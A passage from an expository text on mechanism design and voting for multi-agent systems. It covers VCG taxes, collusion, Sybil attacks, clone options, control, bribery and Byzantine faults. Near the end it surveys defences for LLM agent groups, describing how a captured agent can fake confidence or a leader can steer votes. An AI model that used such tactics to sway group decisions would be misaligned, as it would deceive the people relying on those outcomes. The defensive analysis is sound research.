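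*Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* cites Green and Laffont's 1977 result that if agents may hold any values, no VCG mechanism always balances its budget, whatever rebates it uses. The mechanism can also run a deficit. Suppose three owners each value a shared charging station at 40, and it costs 100. Under the Clarke rule for public projects that Nisan describes, each owner pays the cost minus the others' total value, which is 100 − 80 = 20. The station is worth building, but the payments cover only 60 of its cost.

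To address this problem, Ephrati and Rosenschein propose dividing all the agents into separate voting groups and giving each group's tax to agents outside it. Agents whose goals conflict or overlap should be in the same group, but this can leave few outsiders. In an example with six agents, grouping them by the blocks their goals mention gives three groups. Grouping them by the moves their plans share gives two, and if the timing of moves matters too, all six belong to one group, which leaves nobody to receive the tax.

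Ephrati and Rosenschein point out that the total tax generally falls as the number of agents grows, because a single agent then rarely changes the result. So the waste probably matters most in small teams.

### Work, privacy and computation

Ephrati and Rosenschein considered two ways to divide the work other than equal shares. In one, the agents vote on combinations of a state and a division of the work, which makes the list of candidates much longer. If each action costs the same whichever agent performs it, all divisions of the work for a given state have the same total value, so the vote cannot decide between them.

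The other way is for agents to do more of the work if the chosen state meets more of their declared goals. But an agent that can guess the result could declare a goal far from it, do little or no work, and still vote for the state it really wants.

The tax also requires agents to reveal a lot. Whoever computes it has to know the total for each plan with and without each agent, and the difference is that agent's report. Even publishing the tax reveals information, since agent 2's tax of 3 cents shows that the other two agents together preferred A to B by exactly that amount. In *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, several agents share the counting, so fewer of them learn how any one agent voted and the group no longer depends on a central counter.

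An honest report may also take a lot of computing. In the blocks world, each agent has to work out the most efficient way to reach its goal from each of the six states. The group must then find the best overall plan. To calculate the taxes, it must search again with each agent left out in turn. For twenty robots, that means solving up to 21 optimisation problems. If these are too hard and the group settles for a good plan instead of the best one, the proof of truthfulness no longer holds, because a false report might steer the search towards a plan the agent prefers.

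Bredin, Rus and Kotz, in *The Role of Information in Computational-Resource Allocation*, conclude that after paying for the computation and the truthful reports, a system's owner may do no better than with a simpler mechanism. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, argues that research has limited practical value if it preserves truthfulness by compromising on other practical matters. But a person can calculate the tax by hand for three robots choosing among three plans, so the objection about computation has little force in a case that small.

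### Collusion

The proof of truthfulness covers only one agent lying at a time. Suppose one agent values plan X at 10, and two others value plan Y at 2 each. If all three are honest, X wins by 10 to 4 and its supporter pays 4. But if both of Y's supporters claim 20, Y wins by 40 to 10. Neither of them pays, because Y would still win by 20 to 10 if either one were removed. The group ends up with a plan worth 4 instead of one worth 10. A single agent could also win without paying by posing as two.

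Colluders take a risk if they don't know what the other agents will report. In an example by Green and Laffont, a project is worth 1 to each of two agents and −3 to a third. The first two can get the project for free if each reports a value of 3. But if the third agent reports −5, the reports still sum to 1, so the project goes ahead and each colluder pays 2 for something worth 1.

Green and Laffont proved that no truthful mechanism that always picks the plan with the highest total value can prevent collusion, even if it only has to stop coalitions of one particular size. A designer who knows the coalitions can solve the problem by treating each one as a single agent. Y's supporters would then have to pay 10 for a plan worth 4 to them. An operator could treat each company's fleet of robots as a single agent, but this does not help if two companies collude in secret.

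Large groups offer some protection against collusion. Green and Laffont assumed that agents' values follow a normal distribution and studied coalitions smaller than roughly the square root of the group's size. As the group grows, the probability that any such coalition can gain more than a fixed amount per member approaches zero.

This is less reassuring for artificial agents, because in a group of 10,000 the square root is only 100, and one owner could easily run more copies than that. Green and Laffont also expected colluders to have trouble coordinating. In a large group, the best lie is for all *n* members of a coalition to claim about *n* times their average true value. People who collude without talking would have to guess *n*, but an owner of copied agents already knows it.

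### Paying with artificial points

Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*, replaced money with "convenience points". Their system schedules meetings within an organisation. For each meeting, employees assign points to the possible times, and the time with the most points wins. No one may assign a time more points than they own.

| Employee | Morning | Mid-day | Evening | Tax |
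|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 5 | |

The meeting takes place at mid-day. Without the tax, employee 3 could benefit by falsely assigning no points to mid-day, which would move the meeting to the morning. With the tax, employee 3 would pay 5 points for a time worth 7, gaining 2 points instead of the 3 from an honest report.

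The system destroys the points it collects and regularly gives everyone the same number of new ones. An employee who often gets their way therefore has less influence later. If employees 2 and 3 began with 4 and 7 points, they now have 1 and 6, while employee 1 still has all 5.

The limit on points applies to each time separately because a limit on the total would make the result depend on losing options. Suppose an employee with 20 points in total likes mid-day and evening equally and gives each 10. The other employees give the morning 80 and the evening 69, so the morning wins by 80 to 79. If mid-day becomes unavailable, the employee can give all 20 points to the evening, which then wins by 89 to 80.

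Ephrati and colleagues proved that truthful reporting is each employee's best strategy in each scheduling decision, but their proof assumes that a point has a fixed value. Points are valuable only because they give influence over later meetings, and that influence depends on how many points other people have. This gives employees a reason to lie. For example, if employee 1 owned 7 points and assigned all of them to the evening, mid-day would still win and employee 1 would still pay nothing, but employee 3's tax would rise from 1 point to 3, which would weaken a rival in the next vote.

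The point limit can also prevent honest reports. Employee 2 has only one point left, so cannot show a strong preference about the next meeting until the system issues more points.

The system needs firm control over its users, who must attend the meetings, may not trade points among themselves, and may not restrict when a meeting can take place. These rules are realistic within one company but hard to impose on agents with different owners. Ephrati and colleagues also designed a version that gives users more privacy over their calendars, but its guarantee is weaker because honesty is an agent's best choice only if the others behave as expected.

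### Trading towards an agreement

Agents can also pay each other directly. Im, Fotiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction*, propose a procedure called TACo, in which agents pay for the others' consent with an asset such as carbon emission credits. It works as follows:

1. The agents take turns. Each names the option that is currently best for it, taking into account its own costs and the payments attached to each option.
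2. Naming an option adds a payment to it. If the group finally chooses that option, the agent that named it owes every other agent a fixed number of units.
3. If the process returns to an earlier state, the agents check whether each of them is nearly indifferent among the options still in play. If so, the option that most agents last named wins, and they settle its payments. Otherwise the payment per turn shrinks, and they continue.

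For example, option 1 has a cost of 10 for agent 1 and 7 for agent 2, while option 2 has a cost of 4 for agent 1 and 9 for agent 2. A unit of the asset is worth 0.8 to agent 1 and 1.2 to agent 2, and each turn adds one unit. Agent 1 names option 2, agent 2 names option 1, and agent 1 names option 2 again. Option 2 now comes with two units for agent 2, which reduces agent 2's cost from 9 to 6.6. Option 1 would cost agent 2 8.2, because agent 2 would owe agent 1 one unit. Agent 2 therefore agrees to option 2.

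Im and colleagues proved that the process always ends. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which four aircraft had to agree on one of 24 orders of arrival. In at least three quarters of the cases, the aircraft chose an order with the lowest possible total cost, and the worst choice was 20.3% above that minimum. The median negotiation took 53 steps, or 53 seconds at one message a second. The longest took more than six minutes, which could be too slow for aircraft close to the merging point. Stopping the process after five steps left the median cost 182.7% above the minimum.

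TACo did better than voting in this test, but the comparison favoured it. Each aircraft voted only for its favourite order, and ties were broken at random. With four voters and 24 options, ties are likely to be common. Borda or score voting would have been a harder test.

TACo's main weakness is that it does not make honesty the best strategy. Each agent is supposed to name whatever is best for it at that moment, and Im and colleagues did not study agents that plan ahead. In the two-agent example, if agent 2 named option 1 once more before giving in, agent 1 would raise its offer. The process would still end with option 2, but agent 2 would receive one more unit. TACo also leaks some private information, even though the agents never state their costs. Everyone can see the payments attached to each option, so each choice reveals something about how the agent compares the options.

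TACo doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the system as a whole, and every option on the list may be poor. *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a regulator. Each agent has a limited reserve of the asset. If an agreement would require an agent to pay more than its reserve, the regulator adjusts the costs agents must use when proposing options, and they negotiate again over new proposals. A tax-like setting lets the regulator trade efficiency against speed. This version assumes that agents follow the protocol, so it doesn't remove the incentive to hold out for a better offer.

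### What a program can pay with

A program has no inherent use for money, so a tax affects its behaviour only if its objective counts the tax as a loss. A designer can subtract each payment from the value the program is designed to maximise, or from its reward during training. Telling a language model that it has lost three points may have no effect if none of its goals depend on the points.

The simplest case is a program that spends its owner's money. Varian and Harris (2014) report in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* that Facebook used a VCG auction to sell advertisements. If a bidding program ignores its payments, its owner still receives the bill and has a reason to correct the program. Money also provides the common unit that score ballots lack, but it gives wealthy owners more influence. Two robots may face the same ten-minute delay, but if one owner would pay ten times as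 much to avoid it, that robot's preference counts ten times as much.

An artificial currency can give every agent the same starting budget, but it has to buy something the agents are built to pursue. Bredin and colleagues gave software agents a currency they could spend only on computing time for their current tasks. Agents with more currency relative to their work got higher priority, and the system completed 18% more work than one in which agents took turns. This was a market for computing time, not a VCG mechanism, but it shows that such a currency can guide programs without a link to real money.

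A currency like this deters false reports less well near the end of an agent's work, because an agent facing its last vote has no further use for its points and loses nothing by spending them all on a false report. Holding new votes regularly avoids this, as long as the agent stays in the group. Otherwise, unspent points must keep some value, for instance because the agent's owner can transfer them to another robot.

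Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest recording each agent's debts and letting it repay them later by helping other agents reach their goals. A warehouse robot that owes three minutes could spend three minutes moving another company's boxes. This needs no shared currency, but somebody has to keep the accounts and make sure the robot does the work.

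## Fake identities, duplicate options and captured agents

Nine robots vote by majority, and plan A beats plan B by five to four. If one of B's supporters registers two extra accounts and votes from all three, B wins by six to five, even though every ballot states a true preference. Other attacks change the list of options or take over agents that already have a vote.

Security researchers call the use of fake identities a *Sybil attack*. A mechanism is *false-name-proof* if no agent can gain by taking part under several identities. A person might create extra identities by opening more email accounts, and an owner of software agents might do so by starting more copies.

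### When extra identities cost nothing

Majority rule is clearly not false-name-proof. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, describe a rule for two options that is. If every vote names the same plan, that plan wins, and otherwise a fair coin decides. An agent that prefers A has no use for a second vote:

- If all the other votes are for A, one honest vote is enough for A to win.
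- If the other votes are split, the coin decides whatever the agent does.
- If all the other votes are for B, one vote for A forces a coin toss, and further votes change nothing.

Making a two-option vote false-name-proof greatly weakens the majority, because a single dissenter among 101 agents cuts its chance of winning to 50%. Conitzer (2007) proved in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* that no false-name-proof rule can do better if it treats options alike and never makes an agent regret voting. With three or more options, the best such rule draws two at random and applies the two-option rule to that pair. Even random dictatorship is not false-name-proof, since extra ballots raise an agent's chance of being drawn.

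Payments do not stop agents from profiting from fake identities either. Suppose a depot sells two charging slots in a VCG auction. One robot bids 100 for the pair. Another values the pair at 80, and a single slot is worth nothing to either of them. The second robot loses if it bids honestly. If it poses as two robots that each bid 80 for one slot, it wins both and pays 20 for each. An owner can also outbid a rival under one identity, then abandon that account without paying.

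*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) considers a weaker requirement, under which a rule only has to deter agents from adding exact copies of their ballots. Suppose adding a copy changes the winner from X to Y. If an agent with that ballot prefers Y, it gains by adding the copy. If it prefers X, a second agent with the same ballot would have done better not to vote. The winner under a rule that prevents both cases can therefore depend only on which ballots appear, not on how many agents cast each one.

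Suppose A and B both have supporters. If we swap the two plans' names, the same two kinds of ballot appear, so the winner must stay the same. But a rule that treats the plans alike would have to change the winner. A rule without a lottery must therefore favour some option in advance.

A favoured option can protect the convoy from fake identities. Its five robots prefer speeds of 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, so the median is 7, but the fastest robot can raise it to 8 by adding two copies of itself. To prevent this, the group can add phantom voters who all report a default speed of 5, using one fewer phantom than there are real reports. The median is then 5 if some robots want to go slower than 5 and others faster. If all the robots' reports are above 5, the convoy travels at the lowest of them, and if all are below 5, at the highest. Copies cannot change the result, because they leave the lowest and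 highest honest reports unchanged. Todo and other researchers proved in 2011 that, for single-peaked preferences, rules of this kind are the only false-name-proof ones that treat agents alike and never choose an option when another would be better for some agent and worse for none.

### When extra votes have a price

Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that each vote after the first costs an agent *c*, and that getting its preferred plan is worth 1. Let A have *x* votes and B have *y*, with *x* ≥ *y* > 0. Their rule chooses A with probability

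min(1, ½ + *c*(*x* − *y*))

A plan that gets all the votes wins for certain. With *c* = 0.15, the leading plan has these chances:

| Lead in votes | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 or more | 100% |

An extra vote costs 0.15 and raises a plan's chance by at most 0.15, so an agent never gains by buying one. Wagman and Conitzer proved that, among rules that treat the options alike and never punish voting, no other false-name-proof rule favours the majority more strongly.

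The rule uses chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2*c*). Such narrow leads become rarer as the group grows, so the probability that the majority's plan wins approaches 1. If *c* is 0.1 and each agent is equally likely to prefer either plan, the minority's plan wins about 9% of the time with 101 agents and 3% with 1,001.

This result depends on agents not sharing the cost. Suppose A and B have two votes each and *c* is 0.15. If A's two supporters each buy one extra vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such coalitions, but it gives a five-to-four majority only a 54% chance. If *c* is 0.1 and A's support is between one third and two thirds, this rule picks the minority's plan at least 40% of the time in very large groups.

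Coalitions are normal among artificial agents. For example, an owner of ten robots benefits ten times over when one of them buys a vote. Whether the cost *c* deters this also depends on the stakes, so a registration fee that protects a vote about a short detour may be trivial in a vote about a large contract.

If a designer can limit false names but not prevent them, it helps to know how far to trust a result. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) models each voter as having a random number of identities, whose distribution depends on the safeguard in use. It gives a criterion for comparing safeguards and a statistical test of the outcome.

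### Protecting a default plan

A group can also accept that some voters are fake and prevent them from changing the current plan on their own. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) require a proposal to win more than ½ + σ/2 of all votes, where σ is the share of voters that are fake. Otherwise, the current plan stands.

Suppose four of twenty registered robots are fake, so σ is 20%. A proposal then needs more than 60% of the votes, or at least thirteen. Even if all four fakes support it, at least nine of the sixteen genuine robots, a majority, must also support it. Shahaf and colleagues call this property *safety*.

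They also want *liveness*, meaning that the genuine agents can change the default even if every fake opposes them. In the example, this takes thirteen of the sixteen genuine robots. The required share grows with σ, and when a third of the voters are fake, the genuine agents cannot change the default even if they all agree.

Fake identities have more influence when some genuine agents don't vote. To compensate, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, add "virtual votes" for the default. Suppose two of twenty robots are fake and four genuine ones don't vote, which leaves sixteen ballots. With six virtual votes for the default, a proposal needs twelve of the sixteen ballots to pass. At least ten of those twelve come from genuine robots, so a majority of the eighteen genuine robots want the change. The fourteen genuine robots that vote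 can still reach twelve without the fakes.

If μ is the share of all registered voters that are genuine but silent, a rule can guarantee both safety and liveness only if 3σ + 2μ < 1. An example with five agents shows why. One is fake and one is silent, so 3σ + 2μ is exactly 1. Two situations produce a vote of three to one for a proposal:

- All three genuine voters support the proposal, and the fake opposes it. Liveness requires the proposal to pass.
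- The fake and two genuine voters support the proposal, one genuine voter opposes it, and the silent agent would also have opposed it. The genuine agents are split two to two, so safety requires the default to stand.

No rule can distinguish between these using only the votes. In large groups, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1 if the genuine agents that vote are a random sample of all genuine agents.

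Somebody still has to estimate σ, the share of fake voters. Shahaf and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample of voters, for instance by checking their social media profiles. Software agents have no such profiles, and an owner could start a thousand copies after the inspection. The method therefore needs some other way to limit the share of fakes. It also suits only decisions where the default is tolerable. If the default is to leave an object blocking a fire exit, two fake voters can do harm by preventing a change.

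### Near-copies of an option

Duplicate options can change a result even if every voter is genuine. In the earlier group of five robots, three ranked A over B over C and two ranked B over C over A. B won under Borda by seven points to six, but without C, A would have won by three votes to two. Every robot ranked C just below B, so C could have been a near-copy of B that someone proposed to help B win. Adding C means that B's two supporters each put B two points ahead of A instead of one, while A's three supporters still put A only one point ahead of B.

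Under plurality, a copy usually harms the original by splitting its votes. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, give an example with twelve voters, in which A1 and A2 are versions of one plan:

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A1 | A2 | B | C |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A2 | A1 |
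| 3 | C | A2 | A1 | B |

B wins with four votes, but A1 would have won with five if nobody had proposed A2. Under plurality, an agent can therefore try to stop a plan by proposing a slight variation of it. The economist Nicolaus Tideman recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

Options are *clones* if no agent ranks any other option between them. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or whether any particular other option wins. Instant runoff, Schulze, Split Cycle and a refined version of ranked pairs have this property, but most other well-known rules lack it. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), Tideman devised ranked pairs because instant runoff is independent of clones but does not always elect the Condorcet winner.

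With the twelve ballots, instant runoff first drops A2, whose two votes pass to A1. It then drops C, and A1 beats B by eight to four. But nine of the twelve agents prefer A2 to A1. Independence of clones protects the plan as a whole but doesn't ensure that the group gets the better version. Berker and colleagues study a stronger property, *composition consistency*, which requires the same result as if the group had first chosen between sets of clones and then voted within the winning set. They show how to convert any rule that treats options alike into one with this property.

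Real duplicates are rarely perfect clones. A second route to the spare bay may suit most robots equally well but take one of them past its charging station. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proved that with four or more options, removing one of two near-clones can change the winner under instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze, even if only a tiny share of voters rank another option between them. But in data from elections, figure-skating scores and small deliberating groups, the closer two options were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under these three rules.

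Language models make near-copies very easy to produce. Berker and colleagues mention votes on drafts of a text, where anyone can submit a slightly edited version, and public rankings of AI models, where a developer can enter the same model with slightly different training.

### Control and bribery

*Control* is an attempt to change the result by changing which voters or options are included, without changing anyone's preferences. In a team of programs, the server that registers agents and collects ballots is well placed to do this. In the earlier example of nine robots voting by plurality, A has four votes, C has three and B has two. If the server drops two of A's ballots, C wins, and the missing ballots may look like a network fault.

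*Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) compares how hard it is for an organiser that knows every preference to make a chosen plan win with how hard it is to block one. In the table, "easy" means that a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means that the problem is NP-complete. The Condorcet rule here picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks nothing.

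| Action | Plurality, elect or block | Condorcet and approval, elect | Condorcet and approval, block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add options | Hard | Impossible | Easy |
| Delete options | Hard | Easy | Impossible |
| Add voters | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Delete voters | Easy | Hard | Easy |

Adding plans cannot turn a plan that loses a pairwise vote into a Condorcet winner, because it still loses that vote. Deleting other plans cannot unseat a Condorcet winner, because it still beats every plan that remains. The immunity results for approval voting assume that agents mark each plan without regard to the others. A robot that approves every plan better than the average of those listed might change its marks when the list changes, and the immunity would disappear.

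As with manipulation, worst-case hardness gives small groups little protection. *Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) found that with few voters, blocking a plan by adding or deleting individual options is easy under every rule it studied, including plurality, Borda and Copeland. The paper notes that small groups often shorten a long list before they vote, as software agents booking a holiday for several people might, which gives an agent a chance to remove its favourite's rivals. Rules that resist clones are no safer from such attacks. *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (2024) reports that control, manipulation and bribery are all tractable under Schulze and ranked pairs when there are few options.

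In *bribery*, an outsider pays some agents to change their ballots. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, asked whether a computer can quickly tell if a given budget is enough. The answer depends heavily on the details:

- Under plurality, the problem is easy when votes have different weights, but NP-complete when voters also have different prices.
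- Under approval, it is NP-complete when a briber pays for a whole ballot. It becomes easy if the price depends on the individual marks that change.

In the warehouse, where A leads B by nine votes to eight, a briber can see without a clever algorithm that winning over one of A's supporters is enough.

### Faulty and captured agents

A bribed agent, a hijacked agent and an agent with a broken sensor can all submit the same ballot. Computer scientists call these cases *Byzantine* faults, meaning that the agent may behave in any way, including the most damaging one.

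Suppose that at most *t* of *n* agents are faulty and that a reliable server counts the votes. If A leads B by more than *t* votes, most honest agents prefer A, because A would still lead without *t* of its votes. With nine agents and at most two faults, a six-to-three result is therefore enough to show that most honest agents prefer A, but five to four is too close. Shahaf and colleagues use the same threshold for fake voters.

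Borda gives each faulty agent more influence. With ten plans, one ballot can add nine points to A's lead over B, so the lead has to exceed 9*t* points to be safe against *t* faulty agents. The median is more robust because it always lies between the lowest and highest honest reports if fewer than half of the reports are faulty.

#### Agreement without a trusted counter

If no server is reliable enough to count the votes, the agents must exchange ballots directly, and a faulty agent can send different ballots to different agents. Suppose eight honest robots are split four to four between A and B, and a ninth tells half of them that it supports A and the other half that it supports B. Each honest robot counts a five-to-four majority, but four carry out A and the other four carry out B.

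*Byzantine agreement* guarantees that all honest agents end up with the same value even when some agents are faulty, and that if the honest agents all start with the same value, they keep it. Without digital signatures, this requires fewer than a third of the agents to be faulty. When honest agents start with different values, basic agreement does not guarantee a good compromise. A group can combine Byzantine agreement with voting by first agreeing on each agent's ballot and then having every agent apply the same voting rule to the agreed list. Faulty agents can still vote for a bad plan, but they cannot make honest agents reach different results.

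In *Byzantine Preferential Voting* (2018), Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer extended Byzantine agreement to rankings of three or more options. Their algorithm works when fewer than a third of the agents are faulty, and if every honest agent ranks X above Y, so does the final ranking. They also proved a limit on how closely any deterministic algorithm can approximate the Kemeny ranking under these conditions.

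#### Swarms and language models

Simple swarm rules can be fragile, such as the rule that each robot copies a random neighbour's opinion about the main colour of the floor. If one robot is stuck on "black", the swarm can never settle on "white", because the stuck robot can always start converting the others again. Given enough time, the swarm will settle on "black", whatever the floor looks like. Stopping at an early deadline may prevent this, but it makes the decision less certain.

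When agents share numbers instead, each one can discard its neighbours' most extreme values and average the rest. The weighted mean-subsequence-reduced algorithm (2013) does this, and it guarantees agreement despite a limited number of faulty agents if the network has enough connections. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts this approach to language models. It also criticises an earlier method that gives more weight to agents that report high confidence, since a captured agent can claim to be certain. In the new system, the receiving agent judges how much confidence an answer deserves.

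Language models struggle to agree even without an attacker. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents that exchanged messages and tried to settle on one number. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Larger groups agreed more slowly and less often, and mentioning possible saboteurs in the instructions made agreement less likely. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. The agents ran on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so stronger models may do better. Using fixed code to collect and count ballots would avoid much of this difficulty, since the agents would not have to negotiate when to stop.

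In many systems, a leader proposes an answer that the other agents accept or reject. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a majority can approve a weak leader's poor answer even when other agents have better ones. Counting the votes honestly does not fix this, because the leader controls which answer is put to the vote.

### How well the defences work

Verifying identity is the most direct defence against copies. Conitzer and Yokoo reviewed several weaker checks, such as limits on accounts per internet address, and concluded that they may stop an attacker from getting thousands of identities but not from getting a few, and a few are enough to swing a close vote. Puzzles that only people can solve are useless when the legitimate voters are programs. A manufacturer could instead give each robot a secret key in tamper-resistant hardware and let the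 server accept one ballot per key. This prevents copied software from casting extra votes, but a hijacked robot can still vote with its key, and an owner can still buy more robots.

Giving each owner one vote removes the incentive to add robots. It also gives a company with one robot as much influence as a company with a hundred, which the larger company may reject. The owners could instead fix each company's weight by contract, perhaps based on the floor space it rents. Either arrangement depends on knowing who owns what, because a company could register subsidiaries as separate owners.

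Another possibility is to weight votes by a stake, such as a deposit. If weight is proportional to the deposit, splitting it among several identities gains nothing. Other formulas can reward splitting. If weight is the square root of the deposit, one identity with 100 units has a weight of 10, but four identities with 25 units each have a combined weight of 20. Proportional weights avoid this but give rich owners more power.

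Weighting votes by agents' past performance makes new copies of an agent less useful, since they start with no record. But an agent can behave well in minor votes to gain influence over an important one, and an attacker that captures a trusted agent gets its weight. New identities must also start with no more weight than an agent with a bad record has, or that agent will register again to gain weight.

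None of these measures stops a genuine agent from flooding the ballot with near-copies of a plan. Limiting each owner to one or two proposals does, and a clone-independent rule reduces the effect of any duplicates that remain. Letting an administrator merge similar proposals is riskier, because the administrator could use that power to delete plans. Strict limits can also exclude good ideas, such as the spare bay in the warehouse, if the only robot that thinks of one has already used its proposal. A group could allow an extra proposal when an agent with a different owner supports it, if the group can tell the owners apart.

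## Decisions with several linked parts

A joint action often combines several choices, such as which jobs to do and who does them. With *k* yes-or-no choices, there are 2ᵏ possible plans, which is more than a million when *k* is 20. Ranking that many plans is impractical, so groups usually vote on each choice separately. The results may combine into a plan that nobody wants.

Suppose three robots share a battery that can power only two of three jobs. If they start all three jobs, the battery runs flat and someone has to tow the robots back.

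| Robot | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each job wins by two votes to one, so the robots start all three, even though every robot ranks that plan last.

With only eight plans, the robots could rank complete plans instead. With twenty jobs, they could still vote among the complete plans they have proposed. The winner would then be a plan that at least one robot wants, but the group would miss any compromise nobody had proposed.

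### Separable preferences

The vote goes wrong because each robot's opinion of a job depends on the other jobs. *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (2023) calls an agent's ranking *separable* if its order of the options on each issue doesn't depend on the outcomes of the other issues. Robot 1's preferences are not separable, because it wants job 1 if the group does only one other job but not if the group does both.

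An agent with separable preferences can vote on one part without knowing the results for the others. If each part has two options, it also cannot gain by lying, because its vote on a part affects only that part. If there is a Condorcet winner, majority votes on each part will select it. The Condorcet winner beats every plan that differs from it in only one part, so on each part a majority prefers the winner's option.

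Separable preferences can still lead to bad results. Suppose the robots get a bigger battery, so they can do all three jobs. Each robot saves two minutes from each job it wants and loses five from the job it doesn't want. These preferences are separable, and the votes are the same as before. But each robot loses a minute overall if all three jobs are done, so all three robots would rather do none of them.

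There is no Condorcet winner here, because the majorities form a cycle. Starting from an empty plan, a majority wants to add job 1, then job 2, then job 3, but everyone prefers the empty plan to the plan with all three jobs.

### Voting on the parts in sequence

A group can also announce the result of each vote before it holds the next. In the original battery example, the robots approve jobs 1 and 2, see that adding job 3 would drain the battery, and unanimously reject it, so robot 1 gets its favourite plan. If the group votes on jobs 1 and 3 first, robot 2 gets its favourite, and if it votes on jobs 2 and 3 first, robot 3 does. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which plan wins, as with the agendas discussed earlier.

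The robots still have to vote on the first job without knowing what will happen to the others. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) describes a condition, introduced by the computer scientist Jérôme Lang, that removes this guesswork. Preferences are *O-legal* for an order O if each agent's preference on an issue depends only on issues that come earlier in O. For example, a robot might prefer the north aisle at any speed, but want to drive slowly in the north aisle and fast in the south one. Its preferences are O-legal if the group chooses the aisle first and the speed second. The battery preferences are not O-legal for any order.

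With O-legal preferences and two options per issue, a sequence of majority votes still finds the Condorcet winner if there is one. But it no longer protects against manipulation, because an early result can affect later votes. Suppose three robots choose an aisle and then a speed:

| Robot | Preferred aisle | Preferred speed in the north | Preferred speed in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | Fast | Fast |
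| 2 | North | Slow | Fast |
| 3 | South | Slow | Fast |

If all three vote sincerely, they drive slowly in the north aisle. If robot 1 gives more weight to speed than to the aisle, it can vote for the south aisle, and the group will then drive fast.

### Compact descriptions of preferences

Agents can also describe their preferences over a huge number of plans without listing every plan. Grandi expects programs that vote often on people's behalf to need such compact descriptions, because they will face many interconnected choices.

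One common format is the *CP-net*, or conditional preference network. It is a diagram in which an arrow runs from one issue to another when the agent's preference on the second depends on the result of the first. Each issue has a table that gives the agent's preference for each combination of results on the issues it depends on. Robot 2's CP-net has one arrow, from aisle to speed. The aisle table has one row, "north over south", and the speed table has two, "in the north, slow over fast" and "in the south, fast over slow". With twenty yes-or-no issues that each depend on at most two others, a CP-net needs at most eighty rows to describe preferences over more than a million plans.

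If the arrows in an agent's diagram form no loop, its favourite plan is easy to find by going through the issues in the order of the arrows. The group can also check whether sequential voting suits it by testing whether the profile is O-legal, meaning that no agent's diagram has an arrow from an issue voted on later to one voted on earlier.

CP-nets save space by leaving out how much each issue matters. In the example with the bigger battery, robot 1's CP-net records only that the robot wants jobs 1 and 2 and doesn't want job 3. The CP-net would be the same if the robot lost one minute to job 3 instead of five. A group that collects only CP-nets therefore cannot discover that everyone would rather do nothing than do all three jobs.

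### The discursive dilemma

The same problem arises when agents vote on facts. Suppose three drones may land if and only if the wind is low and the landing pad is clear:

| Drone | Is the wind low? | Is the pad clear? | Should they land? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each drone's answers are consistent, the majority's answers contradict each other, because the group accepts that both conditions for landing are met and still votes against landing.

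The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, called it the *discursive dilemma* and pointed out that it can affect any group that forms judgements on connected questions. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. All three therefore oppose the purchase, although each condition has majority support.

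The questions can come up at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions limit how it can consistently vote. A team of agents that keeps a record of its decisions can get into the same position.

### The List and Pettit theorem

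List and Pettit proved that majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. Their theorem applies to two or more agents that judge at least two basic propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every combination of consistent individual judgements.
- It always returns a consistent set of judgements that settles every question.
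- It treats all agents alike.
- It decides each proposition only from the agents' judgements on that proposition, and by the same standard for all propositions.

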